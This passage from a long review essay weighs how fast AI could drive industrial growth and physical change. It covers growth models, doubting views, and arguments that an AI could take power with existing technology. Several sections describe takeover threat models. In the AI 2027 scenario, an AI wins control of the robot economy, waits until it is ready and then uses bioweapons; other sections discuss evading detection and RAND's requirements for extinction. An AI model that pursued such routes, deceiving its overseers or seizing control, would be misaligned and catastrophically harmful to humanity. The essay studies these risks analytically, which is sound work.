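In the model, metal shortages hardly slow growth, but energy constraints do. Binder calculates that building the capital for an economy four times larger would use up most of the world's oil. His doubling time of nearly two years for an economy without fossil fuels assumes today's costs. At costs projected for 2030, the growth rates imply doubling times of about 1.4 years with nuclear power and 1.5 years with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. The table doesn't include the full cost of giving up fossil fuels. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that reliable power would require far more than four hours of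 storage, and Binder agreed, so the solar doubling time is probably too short.

Epoch AI's report on robot production gives an independent estimate. Denain and Rivière looked at how much production sped up during the Second World War and the war in Ukraine. They estimate that a similar surge in demand would make the output of established types of robot double every 10 to 16 months.

### A slow start and faster methods

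A yearly doubling applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, which no country has today. Machinery makes up about 1% of American output but would make up 17% in the fastest-growing economy Binder finds. Construction would rise from about 5% to almost 20%.

Binder therefore expects a start-up phase of several years. Investors would compete for machine tools and construction workers, and physical goods would at first become more expensive. Electricity generation is already a large industry and expensive to expand, so it would take about four years to double and another two to double again. If the whole economy grows at about the same rate as electricity output, and later doublings take a year each, production would grow 64-fold in the first decade, compared with about 1,000-fold if it doubled every year from the start.

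Growth could later exceed one doubling a year even without new inventions. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder lets the automated economy choose among methods that industry uses or has used. It could do without offices and drivers' cabs. It could also use cheap, short-lived equipment, since an economy that doubled every year would grow a billionfold during the life of a 30-year machine. Some methods from 1947 would become attractive again because they use more labour and less machinery. He estimates that these changes would shorten the doubling time to four to eight months.

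Delays matter more at these speeds. Suppose capital could grow at a rate *a* if it started work immediately, but really starts after *L* years. The growth rate *g* then satisfies

*g* = *a* × e^(−*gL*).

A six-month delay would reduce an economy's growth rate from 0.8 to about 0.59, a loss of roughly a quarter, or from 2 to about 1.13, a loss of more than 40%. Better machines would therefore bring smaller and smaller gains unless construction also got faster.

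Binder's estimates become more speculative when he allows technology that nobody yet uses at scale. The main example is his analysis of a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* describes this analysis as the only public work of its kind that its authors can think of. A power system can't multiply faster than it generates the energy to build another. Today's solar panels take about a year to generate that energy, mostly because manufacturers build them to last for decades. Binder's panels would last only a year, and the whole system, with storage and 1,000 km of power lines, would generate enough energy to replace itself in about ten days. Including factories and construction delays, it could double in about 16 days.

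This is an upper limit for energy production, and other industries might grow much more slowly. Chips, robots and vehicles have longer supply chains, and Binder acknowledges that they are harder to analyse from basic physics. The solar design also relies on a type of cell that no company yet makes in large quantities.

### What the calculation assumes

Full automation is the assumption that matters most. Trammell and Korinek find across a range of economic models that fully automating production, so that machines can replicate themselves, would dramatically raise growth. Automating research would speed up the change but might not be enough to cause it. When people still have to run the machines, each additional machine is worth less than the last. This is no longer a problem once the economy can build machines to do the workers' jobs. On this account, an AI that made brilliant discoveries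 but couldn't run a factory might raise growth less than a more ordinary one that could.

The economists Jones and Tonetti show why partial automation might raise growth less than expected. In their model, tasks depend on one another, so the least productive tasks, or "weak links", limit total output. If no further tasks are automated, productivity growth in the model falls dramatically, even though machines keep improving at the tasks they already do.

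Binder replies that people could move to the tasks that remain. If humans still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, and by then engineers would probably have automated the rest. A 20-fold increase is a little more than four doublings, enough to transform an economy. But this reply depends on displaced workers being able to do the remaining jobs. If those jobs need rare skills or years of training, the shortage would come much sooner.

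A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* suspects that advanced computer chips would be the main bottleneck. Binder answers that chips are a small share of the capital the economy needs, so the economy could build extra chip capacity to make up for long lead times. But a cheap part can still stop production if it has no substitute, and Binder concedes that a bottleneck could be hidden inside one of his larger sectors. He takes his figure for the computing power needed to match a human brain from an estimate by Carlsmith with a plausible range of four orders of magnitude, and raising the cost tenfold tests only part of that range.

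Holding technology fixed at 2017 methods mostly makes the estimate too slow, as Binder's later work shows. Assuming no political restraint makes it too fast, since governments could limit robots, refuse planning permission or tax reinvestment. Binder doubts that such limits would last, because a state that banned the robots would lose the profits to its neighbours and a country that banned them would fall behind its rivals.

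Another commenter asked who would buy all these goods, since nobody needs a new car every other day. The reply was that growth doesn't need consumers, because countries in an arms race or people determined to remake the world could absorb any amount of production. The commenter found those scenarios rather specific. Binder points to a more ordinary source of demand for the early years. Giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. If output doubled every year, however, that demand would sustain less than four years of growth, so the objection becomes stronger later.

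### Possible growth and likely growth

Binder's model shows that an industrial explosion is possible but, as one reader pointed out, shows little about how likely it is. A von Neumann growth rate is by definition a maximum. A forecast would also need the chance that AI can automate nearly everything, and the chance that owners and governments would then choose rapid growth.

Binder accepts much of this. He argues that economists who forecast slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen. That prediction may be right, he says, but it is about technology rather than economics.

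Surveys suggest that the disagreement goes further. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* found that the average economist gave a 61% probability to moderate or rapid AI progress, yet economists as a group expected most economic trends to continue. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* reports a median forecast of 3.5% annual growth by 2050 from economists asked to assume that AI would outperform people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Growth at that rate would double the economy in about 20 years.

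These economists predicted fairly ordinary growth even when they assumed very capable robots. They may have expected slow adoption, since a robot that can do factory work could exist long before a billion of them are doing it. Some also mentioned energy shortages and delays in building data centres. Those are reasonable doubts about timing, but they don't show an error in Binder's calculation, and a few years of slow adoption can't explain a gap between 20 years and one.

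Part of the gap may come from what each side measures. Binder counts physical goods and does not convert them into GDP, because prices would collapse if machines made everything. Economists often reserve the term "explosive growth" for measured output. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) defines it as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 30%. The review concludes that we should not be highly confident of such growth, partly because predicting it means using models well outside the conditions in which they have been seen to work. The same caution applies to Binder's model, since no economy has ever grown without human labour.

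### The scenarios built on these rates

Two detailed scenarios combine growth rates like these with political events. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) imagine the United States and China setting up special economic zones in 2028, where AI plans production and the government waives most regulations. Displaced workers build the factories while an AI instructs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses, much as in Davidson and Hadshar's first stage. By the end of the year, the zones make a million robots a month. Without outside trade, the zones would double in size in about a year, and trade with the human economy makes them grow faster. Critics dispute whether anyone could build so much so quickly.

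To support the one-year figure, Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that Tesla's Shanghai factory produces more than its own weight in cars each year. It makes about 1.5 million tons of cars annually, and they estimate that the factory weighs well under a million tons. This is much weaker evidence than Binder's tables, because a car factory doesn't produce car factories and the estimate leaves out the steelworks and parts makers that supply the factory. For the longer run, they make a biological comparison like Davidson and Hadshar's, and speculate about an ocean-covering system that doubles twice a day, like algae.

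AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a course of action. The United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040 under a plan that Rodriguez and Cox describe as a verified agreement between the two countries to ban runaway intelligence explosions. Industry still grows extremely fast. In the scenario's economic model, world GDP rises about 200-fold during the 2030s, doubling about every 16 months, despite severe negotiated limits on AI progress and robot production. AI Futures Project evidently thinks that governments could slow AI down a great deal and still have growth close to Binder's maximum.

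The doubling time matters a great deal for military power. If two countries' production grows at the same rate and one starts *L* years earlier, it will produce 2^(*L*/*T*) times as much as its rival, where *T* is the doubling time. A two-year lead gives a twofold advantage if production doubles every two years, but a sixteenfold advantage if it doubles every six months. Binder adds that an automated economy would need no workers to make weapons and ever fewer soldiers to use them, so a small country could outgun a much more populous one. But a country with fewer factories might still deter an attack with nuclear weapons, at least until its rival found a way to neutralise them.

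Davidson and Hadshar also think a faster industrial explosion would allow AI to overthrow humanity sooner, because many routes to a takeover involve AI controlling new physical infrastructure. In *AI 2027*, the AI gains control of the robot economy with human approval, then waits until 2030 to kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. The attack itself would not have required producing a million robots a month, but the robots can keep the AI's chips and power supply running afterwards.

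An industrial build-out would be hard to hide. New mines, power lines and factories would appear over several years, giving people far more warning than a secret laboratory would. But in the *AI 2027* scenario, people see all of the construction and welcome it, because the economy is booming and the AI seems trustworthy.

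## The view that the physical world would hold AI to a slower pace

Binder's growth rates are maximums, and many people who build hardware or study how technologies spread doubt that a real economy would come close to them. Most of them accept that AI may soon out-think people, but they argue that a shortage of thinking seldom holds up physical change. Cells take days to grow in a dish and cargo ships take weeks to cross an ocean, and a brilliant scientist has to wait as long as an ordinary one. If they are right, even a superintelligence would need years or decades to remake the world, and people would see most of it happening.

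### Marginal returns to intelligence

Much of the vocabulary for this view comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Economists call the extra output from one more unit of an input the marginal return on that input. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots, so its marginal return on pilots is zero. Amodei suggests applying the same idea to intelligence by asking how much being smarter would help with a given task, and how soon.

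Amodei considers a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He thinks it would still be limited by the speed of the outside world, missing data, unpredictable systems, human rules and the laws of physics, so he doesn't believe it would transform everything within days. He finds it equally implausible that it would change very little, since he can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very smart people would solve much faster.

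### Where the time goes

Experiments on living things often take a fixed time. Amodei says that cell cultures can take days or weeks, animal studies months, and human trials years. The delay is worst when each experiment depends on the result of the last. A project that needs *N* rounds of testing in sequence, each taking time *L*, takes at least *N* × *L*, however fast anyone thinks between rounds.

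Computer chips have the same problem. George Hotz, an engineer whose company comma ships a device about as complex as a mobile phone, points out in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026) that making a chip takes three months and barely involves people. A device that needed eight prototypes in sequence would therefore spend two years in the factory. More factories would produce more chips without shortening that time, so an economy could double its output every year and still wait a long time for a new kind of machine.

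Some questions can't be answered without new measurements. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do much better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Biologists have a lot of data, but much of it is noisy. A survey of the proteins in a tissue sample may not reveal which types of cell they came from.

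Other systems are chaotic, which means that tiny errors in measuring their present state grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Amodei thinks even an incredibly powerful AI could predict a chaotic system, such as three bodies that attract one another by gravity, only slightly further ahead than people and computers can today.

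Chaos does limit long-range prediction, but it's easy to apply this limit too widely. Pilots can't predict turbulence, but they fly through it by correcting course, and engineers mostly choose designs that don't behave chaotically. Chaos would defeat a plan that depended on long-range prediction, but an AI that could watch events and adjust its plans would need much less foresight.

Regulation can also add months or years. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought mention that the US drug regulator must announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead. During the pandemic, it held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. Amodei says that regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power and supersonic flight.

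Rules like these slow down an AI that obeys the law. When Amodei discusses these rules, he sets aside AI with bad goals, which is the case that matters most for existential risk. An AI trying to seize control would not wait for a clinical trial or a building permit. It would still have to wait for cells to grow, and breaking the rules openly would draw attention.

### The logistics of a takeover

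In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, the physicist and science-fiction writer Shahin Kaveh (2026) applies these limits to the scene in *AI 2027* in which an AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. Kaveh accepts that superintelligence is possible, but objects that people who write extinction scenarios write tens of thousands of words about computer science, then describe the killing in two or three vague paragraphs.

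Kaveh thinks some arguments for AI existential risk treat the physical world like a computer that someone can hack. They assume that a superintelligence could copy global supply chains overnight, or attack everywhere at once without being caught preparing. Kaveh argues that moving enough material around the globe to build a machine civilisation would take a long time, and that the logistics of a secret worldwide operation are impossible. Kaveh rejects the chess analogy for the same reason. The stronger chess player can rely on finding a way to win, but chess has no friction or shortage of materials.

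The point about supply chains is weaker against *AI 2027* than against some other scenarios, because the robots in *AI 2027* spend about two years building in special economic zones, with government approval, before the attack.

The point about secrecy is harder to answer. A worldwide attack has many steps, and a mistake in any of them could alert people. If there were 20 steps, each with an independent 95% chance of going unnoticed, the chance that all 20 would go unnoticed is 0.95^20, or about 36%. An AI that already ran the laboratories, the shipping and the security cameras could raise that chance considerably, since few people would be able to notice. Kaveh's argument is therefore strongest when applied to an AI that has to act before people have handed over much of the economy to AI.

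Hotz's complaint about *AI 2040*, the same group's next scenario, is more mundane. The scenario includes a picture of a data centre in the ocean, and he asks whether its creators considered the barnacles. In his experience, suppliers send the wrong part, devices fail at random after 20 minutes, and chips warp in the oven that solders them to the board. He says people can manage all these problems, but human speed is generally not what limits how quickly they are solved.

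Better planning would reduce some of these delays. Careful inspection catches wrong parts, and a company can pay for air freight instead of waiting three weeks for a boat. But the chips would still spend three months in the factory. Hotz, who used to believe in a sudden takeoff, still thinks that machines or some hybrid will probably succeed humanity in the long run. He disagrees with *AI 2040* about how suddenly that could happen.

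### Slow adoption

A technology can work well and still take decades to change much, because people have to find uses for it and learn to trust it. *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk by Arvind Narayanan based on his 2025 essay with Sayash Kapoor, separates invention, innovation and diffusion. A language model is an invention, a code editor built on it is an innovation, and diffusion follows as people adopt the editor and adapt to it. Narayanan sees a big gap between models and products, since a test of what a model can do doesn't show whether anyone will find it useful.

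*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from AI Futures, the group behind *AI 2027*, quotes the main arguments of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay at length. They contrast self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Both improved through a loop in which better performance produced better data. The process took AlphaZero a few hours but took the cars more than two decades, because mistakes on the road can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar limits wherever AI must go beyond existing knowledge by experimenting on people or organisations. They say their argument applies even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast.

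They also found that most of about 50 tools for predicting people's behaviour, such as the risk that a convicted person will reoffend, still used decades-old statistical methods. Hospitals had good reason to be cautious, because one widely used tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice.

AI Futures replies that the boldest users set the pace of adoption. Hospitals may have been slow to buy sepsis software, but in one study 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without asking their institutions. The users who matter most in *AI 2027* are AI companies, the government and the military, which can adopt AI without waiting for more cautious institutions. AI Futures also notes that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice. It concludes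 that self-driving cars have taken two decades to develop because current AI learns inefficiently from data, which could change.

The reply is convincing about software that people can start using the same day, but less so about machinery. A doctor who consults a chatbot doesn't need new equipment, and AI Futures concedes that there are more barriers in industry, especially where companies would have to build robots and refit factories. The comparison with a teenage driver also understates how much experience learning to drive requires, since teenagers have already spent some sixteen years learning how objects and people move. More efficient learning would reduce the number of observations an AI needed, but each observation would still take as long as before.

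### Ways to shorten the wait

Some early warnings about AI included the possibility that gray goo might follow the first capable system within seconds. Quinn (2026), in *sensor-actuator bandwidth is an undertheorized crux about takeoff dynamics*, explains that this would require an AI to get nanotechnology right at the first attempt. A less capable AI would get there eventually, with a lot of trial and error. The "bandwidth" in the title is roughly how much an AI can do to the world, and observe in return, in a given time. Compiling a program returns detailed error messages in milliseconds, whereas having a contractor order a protein from a laboratory takes far longer. Quinn complains that nobody has a good measure of how hard different sciences are, so people struggle to pinpoint where they disagree.

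Information theory sets a minimum number of tests for identifying a design, but that minimum can be low. Twenty yes-or-no tests could pick one design out of about a million (2^20), provided that each test ruled out half of the remaining candidates. Real tests are rarely that informative, because one design's failure rules out few others unless the experimenter understands why it failed.

MacAskill and Moorhouse, like Yudkowsky and Soares, expect AI to reuse old data and to replace slow tests with quicker ones, including simulations. They think it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human work to choosing and analysing the most useful experiments. Companies would also have strong incentives to run more experiments in parallel, first by moving human workers into laboratories and later by using robots. Good simulations make some rounds much shorter (reducing *L*),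 while well-chosen and parallel experiments reduce the number of rounds (*N*).

Parallel testing can also make up for a low success rate. Suppose an AI designed new proteins, each with an independent 10% chance of binding to its target. Finding out which ones bound would require laboratory tests, but a laboratory could test 29 of them together, with about a 95% chance that at least one would bind (1 − 0.9^29). One round of testing might therefore be enough to find a protein that binds, though binding is an early step towards a useful protein.

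There is some historical support for the idea that better thinking would save time. In the 1980s biologists reported the repeated stretches of bacterial DNA behind CRISPR, now a standard tool for editing genes. Amodei notes that it took another 25 years for people to realise it could be used for gene editing. He estimates that about one discovery of this importance is made each year, that such discoveries account for more than half of progress in biology, and that they could be made at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. Hindsight probably makes this argument look stronger than it is, because nobody remembers the equally promising ideas that would have failed in the laboratory.

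Ordinary projects also involve a lot of delay that has nothing to do with physics. In *Superhuman Hardware Design Is The Easy Part*, an article in the investment firm a16z's newsletter, Keil (2026) describes taking eight months to build a first drone. The parts took about a month to arrive and then lay forgotten for about four. Keil downloaded a flight simulator only after crashing the drone into a neighbour's roof. An AI could have avoided most of that delay, but it would still have had to wait about a month for the parts.

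Simulation helps most where people already understand the physics. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, gives the example of Figure, a company that taught a simulated robot to walk and found that the real robot could walk too. Lee adds that this works less well for many other tasks because the simulated world differs from the real one in important ways.

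Amodei concludes that limits that seem fixed at first loosen over time. An AI might invent a test on cells that replaces a slow test on animals, or build an instrument to collect missing data. He expects AI to find ways around most obstacles eventually, but never around the laws of physics.

### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse try to put a number on the result. In their March 2025 paper they argue that AI will probably produce a hundred years' worth of technological progress in less than ten years, starting soon after AI matches human researchers. They use a standard model from economics:

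growth rate of technology = *α* × *S*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*)

Here *S* is research effort, *A* is the level of technology and *α* is a constant. They set *λ* at 0.75, because researchers working at the same time often duplicate one another's work, and *β* at 2.4, because the easiest ideas are found first. When research effort grows by 4% a year, as it roughly has over the past century, the growth rate of technology settles at 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year.

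Making progress ten times faster would require research effort to jump at once by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, and then grow by 40% a year, a total increase of about 620-fold over a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect far more growth than that. Even in their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold each year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade, which in the model produces more than 300 years of progress.

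This version ignores laboratories, so the paper includes another in which research needs both thinking and physical inputs. Thinking has a weight of 0.7 because labour makes up about 70% of research spending. If the physical inputs don't grow at all, the initial jump has to be about 80-fold and the later growth about 57% a year. Together these come to roughly 7,000-fold over the decade, still far below ten million.

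A weakness of the formula is that it allows enough extra thinking to make up for any shortage of equipment. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse instead assume that a growing population of AI researchers soon finishes the work it can do in parallel and then mostly waits for experiments that must happen in sequence. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then makes progress only about 13 times faster. That is still enough for a century of progress in a decade, but this version leaves out the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. They admit that with this assumption "the case no longer seems clear". The result depends heavily on how well thought can replace experiment, and past data provide little evidence about that because no field has ever had millions of times more thinkers than laboratories.

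They also expect the acceleration to be uneven. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology would speed up most, and drug development and particle physics much less. They point out that average progress could reach a century in a decade even if medicine and particle physics stood still. The average is therefore a poor guide to physical power, because a century of progress in mathematics and theoretical economics would not by itself produce any machines.

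### Evidence from 2026

Recent progress has been uneven in much the way this view predicts. On October 18, 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. By the next day the proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and no one had to wait for laboratory work. Lee finds rapid gains in programming, mathematics and cybersecurity, but a surprisingly modest effect on the world outside those professions. Newman likewise wrote in September, in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (2026), that virtually all visible progress was in work that can be done inside a computer.

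The gap could close as the technology spreads, though Lee doesn't expect AI to cause massive disruption in other professions in 2027 or 2028. Progress with robots is also hard for outsiders to judge. Newman says it mostly appears in test facilities and demonstration videos, and that a video may show the only success in 100 attempts.

### How many years of progress per year

Nick Bostrom defined takeoff speed as the time from AGI to superintelligence. The researcher Ajeya Cotra finds both terms too imprecise to be much use, and in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026) proposes a measure based on physical technology instead. The baseline is the average pace of progress over the past 20 years or so in fields such as batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft. Cotra asks how many years of progress at that pace these fields would make in each calendar year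 if, in 2028, AI could do all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers.

Cotra draws three curves. In the first, a fast takeoff, AI improves itself until it is unimaginably capable, while physical technology changes little for some months. AI then needs only months, weeks or even days to create technologies that would have taken people centuries. In the second, a slow takeoff, AI progress can keep accelerating only once machines also automate the physical work behind it, such as making chips. People would see physical signs of this before AI could fully replace scientists, but the world would still become unrecognisable within years. In the third, there is no takeoff, and AI makes research modestly faster or only keeps it from slowing down. Cotra suspects that most sceptics of existential risk from AI expect this third case.

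AI researchers were divided on a similar question before the recent advances. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports their views on an argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave the argument a 41–60% chance of being broadly correct.

Some discussions consider rates well above ten. *My AI Opinions*, a 2026 post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, sets a threshold for superintelligence as an AI that could produce a century of technology in one year if it had its own laboratories and factories. Multiplying each rate by half a year gives the years of progress that a six-month lead would be worth.

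| Years of progress per calendar year | Technological lead from a six-month head start |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 months |
| 10 | 5 years |
| 100 | 50 years |
| 400 | 200 years |

A five-year technological lead might not be decisive. The United States had the atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union but could not impose its will on the Soviets. A fifty-year lead would be more like sending the army of 1991 against the army of 1941. In either case, the leader would still need time to build the weapons it had designed.

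Cotra thinks this number explains much of the disagreement about AI risk. If takeoff is fast, a misaligned AI might easily create a plague that killed everyone, along with machines that let it survive without people. Slowing AI down would then be well worth it, because it would give people a year or two to absorb the technology of 2100 before they had to deal with the technology of 2200.

With a slow takeoff, governments would have years of warning, but they might not use them well. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last century of history happening ten times faster. In their scenario, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. A slow pace also would not stop an AI that was willing to wait, because it could cooperate until the machinery was built, as the AI in *AI 2027* does.

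If there is no takeoff, scenarios that need centuries of new technology would remain impossible for a very long time. An AI with bad goals would have to use roughly the weapons, machines and people that exist today.

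## The view that existing technology is enough to make the case

Several writers on AI risk argue that an AI could take control of the world with the weapons, machines and people that exist today. They leave out molecular machines and other unbuilt technology partly to keep sceptical readers, who can accept the argument even if they think such machines are impossible. According to *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on the blog Nintil, people often dismiss AI risk because the usual scenarios contain "sci-fi" elements, such as an AI that develops advanced nanotechnology overnight.

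### Power in today's world

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) defines dangerous AI partly by its "advanced capabilities", meaning that it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that, when done very well, "grant significant power in today's world". Carlsmith's examples include scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion and military or political strategy. An AI that excelled at hacking and political strategy could therefore qualify even if it were bad at chemistry.

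Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* likewise defines "powerful AI" partly by its access to every interface available to a person who works remotely, such as a keyboard, a mouse, video and the internet.

Carlsmith deliberately set a low bar that any dangerous system would meet, and he accepts that some systems that meet it would not be very threatening. Meeting it therefore doesn't show that an AI would win. He also admits that the tasks that bring power can change a great deal with technology and society. Skill at hacking, for example, would be less useful if AI had already helped people secure their computers.

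To be dangerous in Carlsmith's sense, an AI must also make plans using a model of the world that is good enough to represent what the AI would gain from power over people. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, makes plans, but its model covers only a Go board. An AI that met all these conditions might work against people's attempts to correct it. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

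Carlsmith doesn't assume that AI would improve suddenly or that one system would dominate the world. Many AIs could compete with one another and still leave humans powerless, much as chimpanzees have no say in how people run the Earth even though no single person rules it. He first put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, and later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

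In this account, an AI could get much of its physical power from people. Carlsmith imagines chimpanzees clever enough to design vaccines and winning political and military strategies. They help people when the incentives are right, but would seize power in some circumstances. Even if people kept the chimpanzees contained at first, a new pandemic would create strong pressure to use their vaccine designs. Politicians and armies that refused their help out of caution would lose out to rivals that accepted it. Carlsmith expects similar pressure to use AI, even among people who strongly suspect that it might seek power.

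Delegation of this kind needs no new machinery. It would also happen fairly openly, and people could stop following the advice as long as they could still manage without it. Carlsmith doubts that warning signs would be enough to make them stop. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and governments have discussed it at the highest levels since the late 1960s, but the problem is still getting worse.

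Carlsmith is also cautious about how far a power-seeking AI would get. Its success would depend on its opponents' abilities as well as its own, and future defenders would probably have much better ways to detect and contain it, including other AI systems. An AI that beat the best individual workers might still lose to the best organisations with the best tools. To improve further, it might need more computing power or slow trial and error in the physical world.

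### Human-level AI in large numbers

AIs may not need superintelligence to defeat humanity if there are enough of them. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Karnofsky, of Open Philanthropy, argues that AIs with human-like skills would be a "civilization-level problem" if they were about as numerous as people and sought to disempower humanity. By "defeat", he means killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone, not subtle manipulation. He leaves why AIs might attack to other essays.

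The large numbers would come from copying. A company that could run a million copies of an AI would need about 13 doublings of its computing power to run eight billion, since 2^13 is 8,192. If each copy worked ten times as fast as a person, about ten doublings would match the work of eight billion people. This would take no new science, but it would take an enormous number of chips and power stations, most of which people would have to build.

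Humanoid robots are also still rare, so most of the AIs would have to act through people or equipment already connected to a network. Karnofsky's claim is plausible, but numbers alone don't establish it. *Set Sail For Fail?* discusses the claim in an appendix headed "AI could defeat all of us combined? Maybe!"

Critch and Krueger also don't assume superintelligence, because they think one ability might be enough to make an AI prepotent, meaning unstoppable on a planetary scale. They call such abilities "minimum viable existential risks". They compare an AI that copies itself quickly to a virus, which can kill a large animal without being smarter than it, because the virus only has to overcome the animal's immune system.

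Of the three abilities Critch and Krueger name, only social manipulation clearly works with present technology. An AI that outdid all the world's scientists would presumably rely on new inventions of its own, and an AI that copied itself and consumed resources too fast for anyone to intervene would need machinery that nobody has built. To show what manipulation can do, Critch and Krueger point out that one man's words did much to bring about the Holocaust.

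That example shows that words can mobilize armies and governments. But Hitler also had a party, and later a state, to enforce his orders, and other countries eventually defeated him. Prepotence is a stricter standard, because people must be unable to stop or reverse the change even if they all agree to. An AI that worked mainly through persuasion might never meet that standard, but it could still do terrible harm if people never agreed to stop it.

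### Dangerous power in human hands

Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would give to whoever used it, whether people or machines. His argument therefore doesn't assume that the AI has to escape human control. Discussions of AI risk often separate these cases. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), for example, describes two broad paths to catastrophe, in which people either weaponise AI or lose control of it.

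Nielsen thinks the emphasis on losing control has led people to dismiss the existential risk for the wrong reason. They are used to technology that people ultimately control, so they find a rogue AI implausible and conclude there is no existential risk. But an AI that obeyed every order could still help someone build a catastrophic weapon.

Nielsen illustrates this with Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with considerable scientific expertise. Its leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse they had predicted, and the cult's attacks killed dozens of people. According to a historian Nielsen quotes, police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill more than four million.

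The difference between those numbers suggests that having a weapon is very different from being able to kill millions with it, which supports people who expect practical obstacles to matter. Nielsen worries that AI would supply the competence such groups have lacked.

Nielsen argues that controlling AI is different from being safe from it. He does not predict that AI will stay under control, and he objects when people summarise his view as a worry about misuse. He thinks that work on alignment, which tries to make AI act as people intend, may increase the danger by making powerful AI easier to sell. That conclusion is more debatable, since an AI that nobody could control would be dangerous too.

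Nielsen thinks the best objection is that institutions, with help from AI, will deal with problems as they arise. He agrees that this has usually worked and will keep working for a while. But he worries that a sudden advance could leave institutions unable to cope, because even experts sometimes misjudge what is coming. For example, Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

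Nielsen's argument relies on a superintelligence discovering new destructive technology, though it doesn't assume that machines go rogue. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) focuses more on existing dangers, and argues that AI changes their speed, scale, complexity and interactions.

### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

The most direct test of what an AI could do with existing technology comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains that the team thought humans were too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed for an AI to wipe out.

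The researchers asked whether an AI could succeed and set aside whether it would try. They defined extinction as the death of every human. A few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species, and a disease that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive.

They examined nuclear war, pathogens and climate change because people commonly regard all three as existential threats. They included malicious geoengineering, the deliberate heating of the planet, under climate change. Scientists already have evidence about each danger. Vermeer mentions nanotechnology only as something that people with the most extreme views expect a superintelligence to use.

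The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. However, Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) reports on a Lancet study that considers malicious use of AI and nuclear war unlikely but counts both as extinction threats this century.

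The result for pathogens was less clear. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the researchers as saying they were "not able to determine whether this scenario presents a likely extinction risk", though they could not rule it out. The main obstacle is that communities would isolate themselves once they saw what was happening. An AI would have to reach them all after society had begun to collapse, when the infrastructure it ran on would probably be failing too.

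Ordinary climate change would leave people somewhere to live, if only near the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for centuries. Vermeer writes that enough of them would make the whole Earth uninhabitable, and that this would take less gas by mass than the plastic people produce each year. The RAND report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". It was the clearest extinction threat its authors found, but they were unsure how AI would help bring it about. Production on that scale would also be hard to hide from international monitoring.

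RAND concludes that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it
- control of the key physical systems, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to avoid detection
- the ability to keep operating without human maintainers

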